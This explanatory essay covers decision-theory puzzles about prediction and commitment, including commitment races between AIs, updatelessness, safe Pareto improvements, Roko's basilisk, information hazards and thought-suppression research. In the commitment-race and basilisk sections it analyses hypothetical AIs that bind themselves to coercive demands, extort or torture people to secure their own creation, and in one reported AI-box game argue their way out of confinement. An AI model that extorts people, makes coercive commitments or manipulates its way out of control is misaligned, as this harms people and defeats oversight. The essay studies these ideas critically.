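*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) proposes repairing the original problem by having the agent keep the forecast unpredictable to itself. For its first M steps, the agent looks for a proof that the predictor has forecast one box, and if it finds one, it takes both boxes. The predictor may forecast one box only if it has proved that the agent will take one. If the agent found its proof, it would therefore falsify a forecast that the predictor had proved. This cannot happen if both sides reason soundly, so the agent finds no such proof in the first M steps. It may still prove that if it takes one box, the predictor has forecast one box, and it can then act on that and stop.

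Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply forecast that the agent would take both boxes. Wei Dai, who originated UDT, pointed out that a complete run of the predictor is a proof of its forecast, so an agent that lists all proofs up to a sufficient length will find it. Vladimir_Nesov replied that M is tiny compared with what the agent could do, so the agent decides before it gets that far. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose choices it should avoid predicting. Nesov had no full answer, and he left it as an open problem to prove that the agent and the predictor would both settle on one box. About thirteen years after cousin_it drew up his list, Dai commented that the problem was still open.

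The agent has to think for long enough to see that the predictor is reliable, then stop before it learns what the predictor has forecast. An agent that searches for proofs may well learn the forecast first. Agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements they haven't yet proved have a better chance of stopping in time, because they can learn from similar cases that a predictor is reliable. But they need a record of such cases, and an agent much stronger than its predictor can also make the forecasts fail.

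### Is the problem fair?

Any decision theory does badly if someone punishes agents for following it, so defenders of FDT want to exclude unfair problems. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on how it reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, but Drescher's seems unfair because the predictor responds to the agent's method and computing power.

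Nesov, commenting on Slepnev's list, compared the weak predictor to a rock, because its forecast does not depend on the agent's decision and the problem is defined so that the predictor leaves the box empty. Drescher agreed that the forecast did not depend on the decision in UDT's sense, but questioned whether that was the right sense to use when making decisions. Dai rejected the comparison because the predictor makes its forecast by reasoning about the agent, just as the human does before writing $9.

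Dai would count a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and a problem modelled on bargaining is hard to dismiss by that standard. Others have suggested repeating the problem, so that the predictor can learn the agent's policy from its behaviour in many earlier rounds and the agent's internal workings no longer matter. Slepnev has described several classes of fair problem and found that Drescher's problem belongs to none of them.

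Fairness matters for ranking decision theories, but much less for whether a model of the other side can be a weakness. Employers, lenders and rivals do judge people by how they think, and if an agent does worse against them because it can predict them, the loss is real even if it is unfair.

### Paying not to know

The agent in Drescher's problem would be better off not knowing the forecast. Isaacs and Levinstein describe an EDT agent that would pay to stay ignorant. Before an ordinary Newcomb choice, the experimenters tell the agent that they will reveal what is in the opaque box unless it pays them $1. The predictor has foreseen both whether the agent will pay and which boxes it will take.

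An EDT agent that knows what is in the box will take both boxes, as in Schwarz's variant, where the agent may look inside. It expects to do far better if it stays ignorant, so it pays to avoid finding out.

Isaacs and Levinstein think this is a fairly respectable reason to avoid information. When it pays, the agent foresees a later choice it disapproves of, and would rather keep the dollar and commit itself to one box if it could. They think EDT does worse in their case of the prisoner who pays to make a warning light less informative, because no later decision depends on what he learns. They compare him to a migraine sufferer who would be glad to learn she had once paid for extra false warnings, since today's warning might then be one of them.

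Arif Ahmed, one of the best-known defenders of EDT, replies by distinguishing several senses in which a theory might be like an ostrich. In the sense he prefers, an ostrich tampers with its beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT does not recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they object that the payment is foolish, whatever one calls it.

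Another reply is that the prisoner's calculation depends on a disputed view about what he should believe when two of his experiences are exactly alike. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so the prisoner never has the same experience twice. When he sees a dim red light, he is 86.7% sure that he faces torture if he is a payer, and 90% sure if he isn't. An EDT agent still pays to have the lower probability. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that EDT would probably give a different answer with an extra rule, ratifiability, which allows only acts that still look best once the agent has decided on them. They reject the rule because it sometimes forbids every available act.

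Captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, and the payers are also a dollar or two poorer. So the usual argument for EDT, that its followers end up rich in Newcomb's problem, fails here. This is good evidence against EDT, but not against every agent that avoids information, since the agent that pays to keep the box closed does expect to be richer.

When an agent deduces a forecast, its own reasoning produces the harmful knowledge. It cannot avoid that knowledge by refusing to look, so it would have to commit itself before it started reasoning.

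### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and take no account of how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. Such an agent adapts to every commitment it learns about, so it does best to make its own commitments before it learns about anyone else's and let others adapt to them.

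The agent that moves first is the one whose commitment the other takes into account, even if it commits later in time. Suppose engineers write program A in 2040 and program B in 2090, and the two meet in 2100. A spends decades working out what later programs are likely to demand, then chooses its own demand to fit. B commits itself to a large share on the day it starts, without considering A. B has moved first, although it was written fifty years later, because A's choice depends on B's commitment. The human who writes $9 also moves first in this sense.

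The danger is that two agents may both commit without knowing of each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

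These standards can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose A and B have to divide $100, but B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, so A gets about $67 and B about $33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A will fight for its $67 and B will punish any demand above $50, even though neither set out to exploit the other.

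*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives a newer example. Two AIs can each build a successor that is bound to demand 60% of a contested resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before they find out that their demands are incompatible.

The incentive is easy to see with some simple assumptions. Let conflict destroy the resource. Let an AI that has waited accept the 40% that a committed rival leaves it, and let two AIs that have both waited split the resource evenly. One AI's share is then:

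| | Rival locks in 60% | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Lock in 60%** | 0 | 60 |
| **Wait** | 40 | 50 |

If p is the chance that the rival locks in its demand, locking in is worth 60(1 − p) and waiting is worth 40p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 10p. Locking in is better if p is below 20%. So if each AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will lock in, both will lock in and get nothing. If instead they have accurate beliefs about each other and play the same way, each locks in one time in five and gets 48% on average, slightly less than if neither could commit.

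Two AIs could try to avoid conflict by making conditional commitments, where each demands 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible demand. But as DiGiovanni notes, an AI might keep its commitment unconditional because it expects that a rival would see this condition and exploit it by demanding more.

### Does updatelessness help?

An updateless agent keeps to the policy that was best in advance, unlike Kokotajlo's cowards, who adapt to what they learn. If that policy was to insist on half, the agent still insists on half after discovering that a rival has locked in 60%. A rival that foresees this gains nothing by moving first, so in principle the agent can study its rivals as much as it likes.

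Martín Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that an updateless agent still faces the original problem of deciding when to stop thinking and commit. The policy that looks best in advance depends on what the agent believes at that point, and no real agent can think everything through before it chooses a policy. If it thinks for longer, it will choose more wisely, but it may also learn what others have committed to and start adapting to them. If it stops early, it avoids that danger but may commit to a foolish policy. Kokotajlo had already remarked that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible.

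Suppose an updateless AI starts out believing that few rivals will make large demands and that most will give in to a firm demand. It may then judge that its best policy is to demand 60% of the resource whatever happens. If it later meets a rival with the same policy, it will not back down, because the policy was a good one given its starting beliefs. The two AIs will destroy the resource even though each is following its decision theory correctly.

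One reply to Soto was that a well-designed agent should never find true information hazardous. It should sometimes be willing to crash into bullies, so that they gain nothing by bullying it, and should reward those who try to cooperate. Soto accepted that many topics may be safe to think about in practice, given an agent's starting beliefs. But he thought that only a completely updateless agent could be safe from all information, and that complete updatelessness was a bad idea for agents whose starting beliefs leave out much of the world. Soto seems right about agents with limited computing power. Updatelessness solves a problem like the open box, where the agent can list the possibilities in advance, but an agent meeting an unfamiliar rival can't list them.

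*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a partial remedy. An agent may fail to think of a possibility, which is different from giving it a low probability. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its starting beliefs to what they would have been had it known of the possibility all along, then follows the policy that looks best under those beliefs. For example, an AI that learns of the Nash bargaining solution could reconsider a demand it made before knowing about it.

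The proposal assumes that an agent can separate discovering a new idea from receiving new evidence, but an AI that meets a rival with a strange standard of fairness gets both at once. Rivals may also try to exploit the proposal by introducing ideas that would make the agent lower its demands. And the proposal does little to help two agents that were aware of all the relevant possibilities but misjudged how likely they were.

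### Waiting

Agents could also put off committing until they know more. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her sweets. Luckily, she couldn't bind herself to the threat. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that the resolution didn't bind him.

Everyone would benefit if everyone waited, but each agent has a reason to commit a little earlier than the rest. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass and let a pot of money grow, or take the larger share and end the game. Both gain from passing for a long time, but each wants to take just before the other does. In the 60% case, an AI should wait only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival won't. An AI that is sure its rival will wait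 should therefore commit at once.

Delay therefore needs a safeguard, such as a way for each side to verify that the other is still uncommitted, or developers who don't give their systems the power to bind themselves early. Kokotajlo has also suggested that an AI might keep thinking about most things but put off detailed thought about hostile rivals until it has found a sound way to bargain. This would restrict the AI less than putting off all thought, but it assumes that the AI can tell in advance which lines of thought to avoid.

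### Would capable agents race at all?

Yudkowsky thinks they would not. In his view, commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. Suppose you and I have $10 to divide. I think $5 each is fair, but you demand $6, and we both get nothing if I refuse. I can accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. You then average slightly less than the $5 you would have got by asking for a fair share, and making your demand earlier doesn't change this.

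The method would help somewhat with the two AIs that divide $100 by different standards. B thinks that A deserves $50, and A demands $67. B agrees a little less than three quarters of the time, so A averages slightly under $50 and has no reason to exaggerate. But they still fight about a quarter of the time, even though each asks only for what it thinks is fair. B averages about $25, less than the $33 it would get by always giving in.

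The method also works only on rivals that respond to it. A rival may have bound itself before considering how B would react, or may have reasoned that others would exploit any compromise. Such a rival will not reduce its demand, so B suffers the harm of resisting without getting the benefit. Bob faced the same difficulty with people who threaten everybody. Races make it worse because they give agents a reason to commit before making any forecast.

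In his original post, Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He doubted that this would hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A person can seldom make a lifelong commitment at will, but an AGI may only need to change its code, and others may be able to check that code, which makes the commitment more credible. Some AGIs may be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less than it restrains people. He also observed that people threaten and fight each other when there is no government to stop them.

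Kokotajlo has since become more hopeful. He argues that real agents rarely start out judging actions only by their consequences. People have inherited a dislike of being exploited and some shared ideas of fairness, and an agent that expects to meet many such opponents has less reason to bully. He expects AGIs to manage these conflicts at least as well as people do. Dai is less confident, because people often give in to threats and AIs that learn from people may do the same. Kokotajlo answered that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. That is a fair point about societies with governments, but it offers little reassurance about two AIs with no authority above them. Kokotajlo still treats the problem as one of his main priorities.

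### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't be relied on to avoid incompatible demands, they might at least make the resulting conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. DiGiovanni stresses that the agents don't have to agree on what is fair.

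One kind of improvement is a simulated conflict. The agents bargain exactly as they would have otherwise, but if they fail to agree, they abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Another is a surrogate goal. Suppose Bob builds an AI to look after his money and also makes it care about a worthless statue. He designs it to give in to threats against the statue as often as to threats against the money. If smashing the statue is slightly easier for Alice than destroying the money, she will threaten the statue. She extracts about as much as before, but when a threat fails, Bob loses only the statue.

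However, agents may demand more if they know that conflict will be less harmful. In the 60% example, suppose a simulated war leaves each AI with 45% on average when their demands collide. If each still locks in its demand one time in five, each averages 49.8%, up from 48%. But if p is the probability that the rival locks in, locking in is now worth 60 − 15p and waiting is still worth 50 − 10p, so locking in is better whatever the rival does. Both AIs will therefore lock in every time and end up with 45%, less than the 48% they averaged without the simulated war.

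An agent therefore wants assurance that its counterpart won't demand more because an improvement is available. DiGiovanni discusses two precise versions of this condition. "Participation independence" requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not taken part. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part. For example, an AI might demand 60% whether or not its rival takes part, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. This AI satisfies the first condition but violates the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

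An agent might also decline an improvement that would benefit everyone because rivals who opt out may bargain harder against those who take part. Agents may also insist on different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, all agents will prefer to take part and none will do worse than if it had conceded everything. The result assumes that agents commit independently, don't expect those who opt out to punish participants, and can each verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. The independence assumption is the most troubling in a race, where agents commit early to influence each other. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core of the argument may hold without it.

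Some improvements need less insight into the other side's reasoning. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. Players might disarm by promising not to use certain actions. They might also play a "token game", in which they only announce moves, and promise to let the result determine what they do in the real game. Or they might credibly reveal how they would have played by default and promise to act on that basis.

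Proofs that such promises help everyone typically rest on assumptions about how people or programs play, such as that they discard any action that is worse than some other action whatever their opponents do, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Even under such assumptions, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-hard in some cases, though they give efficient methods for finding one in others. An agent with limited computing power may therefore miss an improvement that would have prevented a fight.

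Agents still have a reason to commit early, since the one that locks in a large demand gets the larger share when its rival gives way. Timing may also matter for the improvements themselves. DiGiovanni thinks AIs would probably use them by default, but might accidentally rule them out by committing hastily. Developers could also rule them out, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then kills everyone who could approve, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal. There is also an argument that surrogate goals work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that fixes its demands before it cares about the statue may set them too high, because it expects others to threaten only the statue, which it doesn't yet mind losing.

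## Roko's basilisk and the idea of harmful information

Roko's basilisk is the best-known case of acausal extortion. The supposed threatener is a future AI that may never exist. According to Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*, the LessWrong user Roko posted the idea on 23 July 2010 under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Roko argued that such an AI might punish people who had foreseen it and had not done enough to help create it. The argument got its name because it seemed to endanger people as soon as they heard it, much as the basilisk of legend kills with a glance and the basilisk in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" is an image that kills anyone who looks at it.

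### Roko's argument

Roko started from two of Yudkowsky's ideas. One was that a superintelligent AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder, which Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. The other was timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT under which two agents that understand each other's reasoning can cooperate without any contact. Going by LessWrong's own account of the episode, the argument runs roughly as follows:

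1. People may one day build a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's considered values.
2. Such an AI would prevent enormous harm, so it would want people to build it as soon as possible.
3. People who know that humanity might destroy itself could help by giving money, and they would give more if they expected to suffer for holding back.
4. The AI would therefore commit itself to punishing people who knew and did not give everything they could spare, and it would carry out the punishment once it existed.
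5. People can work this out now, so the prospect of punishment should move them now.

Roko added that those who had already considered the argument were the likeliest targets, since they were better placed to work through the AI's code in their own minds.

Roko concluded that nobody should ever build an AI of this kind, though popular versions of the argument usually conclude that everyone had better help build it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* quotes an exchange from the original discussion in which a commenter named Gerard said that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the developers' gates rather than donations. Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks."

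The reasoning does seem to work for a suitable pair of computer programs. Suppose an early program has the complete code of a later one and is certain that the later one will run. The code makes the later program act in line with the early one's preferences if the early one has left it money, and against them if not. The early program reads the code and pays, although nobody has sent it a message. If the later program followed causal decision theory (CDT), its code would show that it would never punish anybody, and the early program would keep its money.

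A threat can work without being sent only if there is prediction, gain, commitment and a demand that the victim can work out. The two programs can meet these conditions because one can read the other, but a person thinking about an AI that nobody has designed has no program to read.

### Would a well-meaning AI do this?

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an AI with humanity's values would torture people for not helping it. RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience, quotes him in its article *Roko's basilisk* as putting the probability at about zero. He said that if he had expected a design to do this, he would have built a different AI. Roko had granted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian". If building the AI a year earlier would save millions of lives, the AI might decide that those lives outweigh the suffering of a few people who didn't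 donate.

Later versions often avoid this dispute by dropping the AI's good intentions, so that it punishes people simply because it wants to exist. But then people have much less reason to build it, and anyone who foresees its cruelty has an excellent reason to stop others from doing so. Premise 2 is also weaker than it looks, because an AI with humanity's values might well prefer careful builders to quick ones.

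Gerard's mob raises a problem for premise 3, which says the threat would bring in more help. The threat did not even win over Roko. A defender might answer that opposition is pointless because somebody will eventually build the AI, so frightened people will choose to be on its side. But if the AI is coming whatever one person does, that person's help is worth very little to it.

### Punishing people for the past

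Most early criticism on LessWrong concerned premise 4. Critics argued that by the time the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help create it, so punishing them would achieve nothing.

This objection is decisive if the AI follows CDT. For anyone who rejects CDT, it may prove too much, because it would also count against keeping useful promises. A trader who has already received the goods gains nothing further by paying for them, at least if nobody else will find out, yet sellers would rather deal with someone they know will pay. If an agent can bind itself to keep a promise it would later benefit from breaking, it can presumably also bind itself to carry out a threat it would later benefit from dropping. Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that most challenges to the view that rational agents always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma also challenge this objection.

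Punishing people might also cost a superintelligent AI very little. Suppose one person's help is worth 1,000 units to it, and punishing her costs it 1 unit. Let h be the probability that she helps if the AI is the kind that punishes, and g the probability that she helps if it isn't. Being the kind that punishes pays if

1,000(h − g) > 1 − h

If h is 1%, g only has to be below about 0.9%. Punishing 99 people in 100 could then be worthwhile for the AI even if it produced only a tiny increase in the number who help.

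But there must be some increase. If she would be just as frightened of an AI that never hurts anyone, h equals g, and the AI gains nothing by punishing her. The argument therefore works only if people's fear can depend on what the AI would actually do.

### What a person would have to know

Yudkowsky thought that it could not. As LessWrong's account quotes him, an AI that wanted to blackmail people would much prefer that they believe in the punishment without it having to punish anyone. The same temptation exists in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player would like to defect while the other expects cooperation. To rule out a bluff, a player needs very detailed knowledge of the other. Two AIs that could examine each other and badly wanted to cooperate might manage it. Yudkowsky believed that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become vulnerable to this kind of blackmail even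 if they tried. He also asked why anyone would try, since the only result would be to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023), by a LessWrong moderator, adds that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count as modelling it. Making a specific, conditional deal with the AI would require simulating it in high resolution, and Raemon would want a brain at least the size of a planet to do that.

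One could answer that a person might only need to understand the small part of the AI's reasoning that settles whether to punish, and that this part might be as simple as Roko's argument. Drescher's weak predictor could foresee what a much more powerful agent would do just by knowing its general method. Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes at length, argues that distant civilisations would reach agreements through short proofs about one another, because simulations take a lot of computation. If he is right, a planet-sized brain may not be needed.

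That would remove the obstacle of computing power, but a proof about a future superintelligent AI's behaviour would still need premises about how the AI will decide, which nobody knows. Drescher's predictor, by contrast, was told how the agent decides. The AI could also follow all of Roko's reasoning, notice that people in 2010 could not check whether it would act on the conclusion, and leave them alone.

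Ignorance may not always protect every agent from extortion. One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that extortion between people and future AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what will happen once AI exists. AIs may know much more about each other than people know about them.

### Which AI, and why obey it?

The AIs that people imagine also make conflicting demands. Roko's AI wanted money for reducing the risk of human extinction, while the AI in popular retellings wants people to build it quickly. Someone who gives her savings to a campaign for slower, safer development might satisfy the first AI but be punished by the second. Another AI could punish people for helping its rivals or for giving in to blackmail.

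Defenders reply that these possibilities are not equally likely, because Roko's version is the one people have heard of, and so people and AIs would naturally settle on it. But an idea's fame on the internet has little influence on what kind of AI engineers eventually build, or on its goals. Even if the rival demands don't cancel out exactly, they can still leave a frightened person without clear instructions.

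Yudkowsky advised accepting every trade that benefits both sides and ignoring every attempt at blackmail. This is sensible, but nobody has turned it into a theorem. According to LessWrong's account, researchers have not formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, nor has anyone formally shown that agents following theories like Yudkowsky's would give in to blackmail.

The most troubling reply to the refusal policy is that an ideal agent may refuse every threat, but people aren't ideal agents. Someone may sincerely resolve to ignore blackmail and then worry about it until she gives in. Someone else may have spent months thinking about the AI before hearing that refusal was an option. A threatener with good records of the past might be able to identify such people and threaten only them.

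Human weakness makes some people easier to frighten, but it raises g as well as h in the inequality. A frightened donor gives because of something she read online, and she would have given just as much if the future AI were harmless. The AI can therefore have her money without punishing anyone, so her weakness makes bluffing more profitable but gives the AI no reason to carry out the threat.

Roko's argument fails because people can't tell an AI that would punish them from one that wouldn't, so punishing them would not have gained the AI any extra help. This is a strong reason to dismiss the argument as it applies to people today, but it does not prove that every possible variant fails. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky does not consider open discussion of bargaining with possible superintelligences provably safe.

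### Four ways an idea might do harm

Bostrom defines an information hazard, or infohazard, as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. An unsound argument would not seem to qualify, but true information about it could, such as the fact that somebody has made it. Bostrom imagines a man, Bob, who believes that a certain scripture is literally true and always obeys it. The scripture tells people to drink seawater, but Bob hasn't read that part. Learning this true fact about the scripture would harm him. Bostrom calls this an ideological hazard, because the harm depends on how a piece of information combines with a person's false or incomplete beliefs. Someone with unusual beliefs about decision theory and AI could be in Bob's position when she reads Roko's post.

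Bostrom's paper classifies hazards by how the information is conveyed and by the kind of harm it does. These categories help separate several dangers that people often conflate when discussing the basilisk.

Roko feared that people's knowledge of the AI would give it a reason to threaten them. Bostrom describes an everyday equivalent, which he treats as a commitment hazard. A target who learns that a blackmailer holds incriminating information "is delivered into the extortionist's clutches". Such cases are real, but the basilisk poses this danger only if some version of Roko's argument is sound.

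An idea can also help attackers who had not thought of it. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard and distinguishes it from a data hazard, which involves specific details such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A skilled team may need only the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to an idea that is already public can make it more dangerous, because attackers have many options and want to know which are worth trying. If a government constantly talks about defending against viruses, its enemies may conclude that viruses are worth trying as weapons.

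People are more likely than an AI to use the basilisk to manipulate others. A fraudster or cult leader could tell followers that only their donations will save them from the AI. This could work without any AI, as long as the followers were frightened. An AI could also use the idea. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* believed that a person playing an AI locked in a box had at least once used a similar argument to persuade another player to let it out. One argument for describing such tricks openly is that people who have already heard one are harder to surprise with it.

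Yudkowsky was more concerned that somebody would repair the argument. He said in 2014 that he knew of further obstacles to the basilisk but would not describe them, in case the ones he had described turned out to be flawed. But nobody can check obstacles he keeps to himself, and an anxious reader may wonder whether they exist.

The argument can distress people whether or not it is sound. Bostrom uses the term "psychological reaction hazard" for information that makes people sad, disappointed or otherwise worse off just by learning it. He also describes an evocation hazard, where the harm comes from how the information is presented. A vivid account can set off mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not, so a writer who describes the tortures in detail may do more harm than one who sets out the premises.

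Finally, the basilisk can waste attention. Even if the argument is unsound, it may keep a person from thinking about things that matter more to her, and it may put others off a whole field. Bostrom notes that serious academics sometimes avoid subjects that attract cranks because they fear for their reputations. LessWrong's account suggests that strange ideas like Roko's may drive conventional computer scientists away from research on controlling AI.

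### The ban

Yudkowsky soon replied to Roko's post, calling him an idiot and writing, partly in capital letters, that people must not think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He said that only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat. Roko had mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky said he was removing the post so that it would not cause nightmares or provide that motive, though he doubted that anybody knew enough to create such a motive. He also deleted the discussion and banned the topic from the site for several years.

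Many outsiders naturally took this to mean that he believed the argument. A few months later, an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki that LessWrong was censoring an idea too horrible to read, and the entry grew into its own article. Because LessWrong's users could not discuss the topic on their own site, RationalWiki was the main source for years. Its editors thought that Roko had been trying to promote Yudkowsky's work. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, sites repeated the claim that people used the argument to raise money, but none gave an example.

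In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that, for someone committed to timeless decision theory, thinking about bargains like the basilisk's makes them more likely to happen. The theory's inventor had instead concluded that an agent following it properly would ignore blackmail.

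Yudkowsky said on Reddit that year that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and that he had never believed an AI with humanity's values would torture people. He had been shocked that Roko promptly published an idea that Roko thought would get its readers tortured. He also feared that some unknown variant might work. He reasoned that reading about the idea could not benefit anyone, so even a small chance of harm justified deleting the post. RationalWiki reports that he has since called removing the post "a huge mistake".

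The flaw in his reasoning is that deleting the post exposed more people to the idea. Bostrom, whose paper came out the following year, warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because secrets are alluring and an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist. *A few misconceptions* argues that if Yudkowsky thought someone might repair the argument, he should not have used it for a loud public lesson, and if he didn't, the ban served little purpose. LessWrong has since lifted the ban.

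The episode is weaker evidence against suppression in general. Successful censorship attracts no publicity, so people remember the failures. A commenter on *A few misconceptions* mentioned a Reddit technology forum where a program removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky might have had more success by quietly deleting the post and explaining his reasons to Roko in private, though even that might not have worked once other users had read the post.

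### People who worry about it

Auerbach's article described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by the basilisk and repeated a friend's remark that belief in it might be a "referendum on autism". Readers of LessWrong and related blogs answered questions about the basilisk in a 2016 survey. Of about 1,470 who gave an opinion, 5% said that Roko's argument was correct, although several of these said they did not know what it was. Of about 1,500 who said how long they had worried about it, 47% had never worried, 47% had worried for an hour at most, and eight people had worried for more than a month. Autism was associated with a somewhat higher chance of anxiety about the basilisk, but anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder were associated with a much higher one.

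These figures come from volunteers, and badly frightened people might have avoided the questions. The figures still suggest that lasting distress was rare among people who knew the idea well. They can't show whether the basilisk makes people anxious or anxious people dwell on it. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article on the basilisk as a form of "implicit religion", traces how the argument draws on older religious ones.

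Rare distress can still be serious for the people who have it. Raemon reported in 2023 that LessWrong's moderators heard from a worried new user about once a month. Other users would explain why there was nothing to fear, and the newcomer would ask about a special case they had not covered. Raemon thinks these people are often caught in a loop where seeking reassurance keeps the anxiety going.

The content of this fear makes the loop worse, because a person who fears that thinking about an AI in detail puts her in danger has to think about the AI to find out whether she is safe. She then has one more reason to be afraid. A reader who had worried for about ten months replied to Raemon's post that their main fear was of having already thought about the AI in too much detail. Reading several pages of explanation had left them "somewhat stuck". Critch's claim that agents don't need detailed simulations,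 which Raemon had included as a comfort, made the idea scarier for this reader.

Raemon argues that people should stop thinking about acausal extortion, because thinking about it probably makes the danger worse if it is real and is mostly a waste of time if it isn't. A real danger might have a remedy that someone could find only by thinking about it. But a frightened person with no special knowledge is unlikely to find one, so the argument is a reasonable guide for them.

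Raemon's advice is mostly practical and includes sleep, exercise, time with friends and finding something else interesting to think about. Someone who wants to talk the fear through could ask a friend to take it seriously for one or two conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. Raemon suggests a therapist for people who are very anxious, and a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. A commenter added that the therapist does not need to understand acausal trade.

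A commenter objected that soothing people's feelings does not answer their question, and that people already indignant at not being taken seriously will notice. Raemon admitted to not knowing what works and had never seen anyone go from being really worried to not being worried. However, Raemon knew roughly a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously and lived ordinary lives without fear of extortion. This suggests that understanding the subject need not be distressing, though calm people may be more likely to stay interested in it.

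### Does trying not to think about it work?

Many people believe that trying to suppress a thought makes it come back more strongly. The belief owes much to experiments that Daniel Wegner and colleagues began in the 1980s. They told participants not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they said "white bear" or thought of one. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes the standard design, in which one group suppresses the thought for several minutes while a control group does not. Both groups may then think about anything. In this later period, the suppression group often thought about the bear more than the control group did, which psychologists call a rebound.

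Wegner explained the results with two mental processes. One takes effort and looks for other things to think about, and the other checks, almost without effort, whether the forbidden thought has returned. When a person is tired or distracted, or stops trying, the first process weakens while the second continues to check for thoughts of the bear, which keeps them easy to bring to mind.

Later reviews support only part of this account. *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001) combined the results of controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound after suppression. The rebound was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, but few studies had included them. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) analysed 31 studies and separated those in which participants were also under mental load, such as a second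 task or time pressure. The rebound appeared with or without the load. During suppression, however, people had the thought more than those told to concentrate on it only when they were under load.

The rebound may not be real. Niczyporuk points out that in 46% of the cases Wang and colleagues analysed, the difference went the other way. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and once Wang and colleagues corrected for signs of this bias, the rebound was no longer statistically significant. The finding that suppression usually reduces a thought while people are trying to suppress it still held after the correction.

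Another kind of experiment gives more encouraging results. Participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some of the pairs. They recall the second word for some of these and keep it out of mind for others. In a surprise test at the end, they remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs they did not see in the middle stage. In *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, Clark, Todorovic and colleagues examined 500 measurements of this effect because some attempts to reproduce it had failed. Niczyporuk concludes that the effect replicates well in healthy people and that suppression can work for them.

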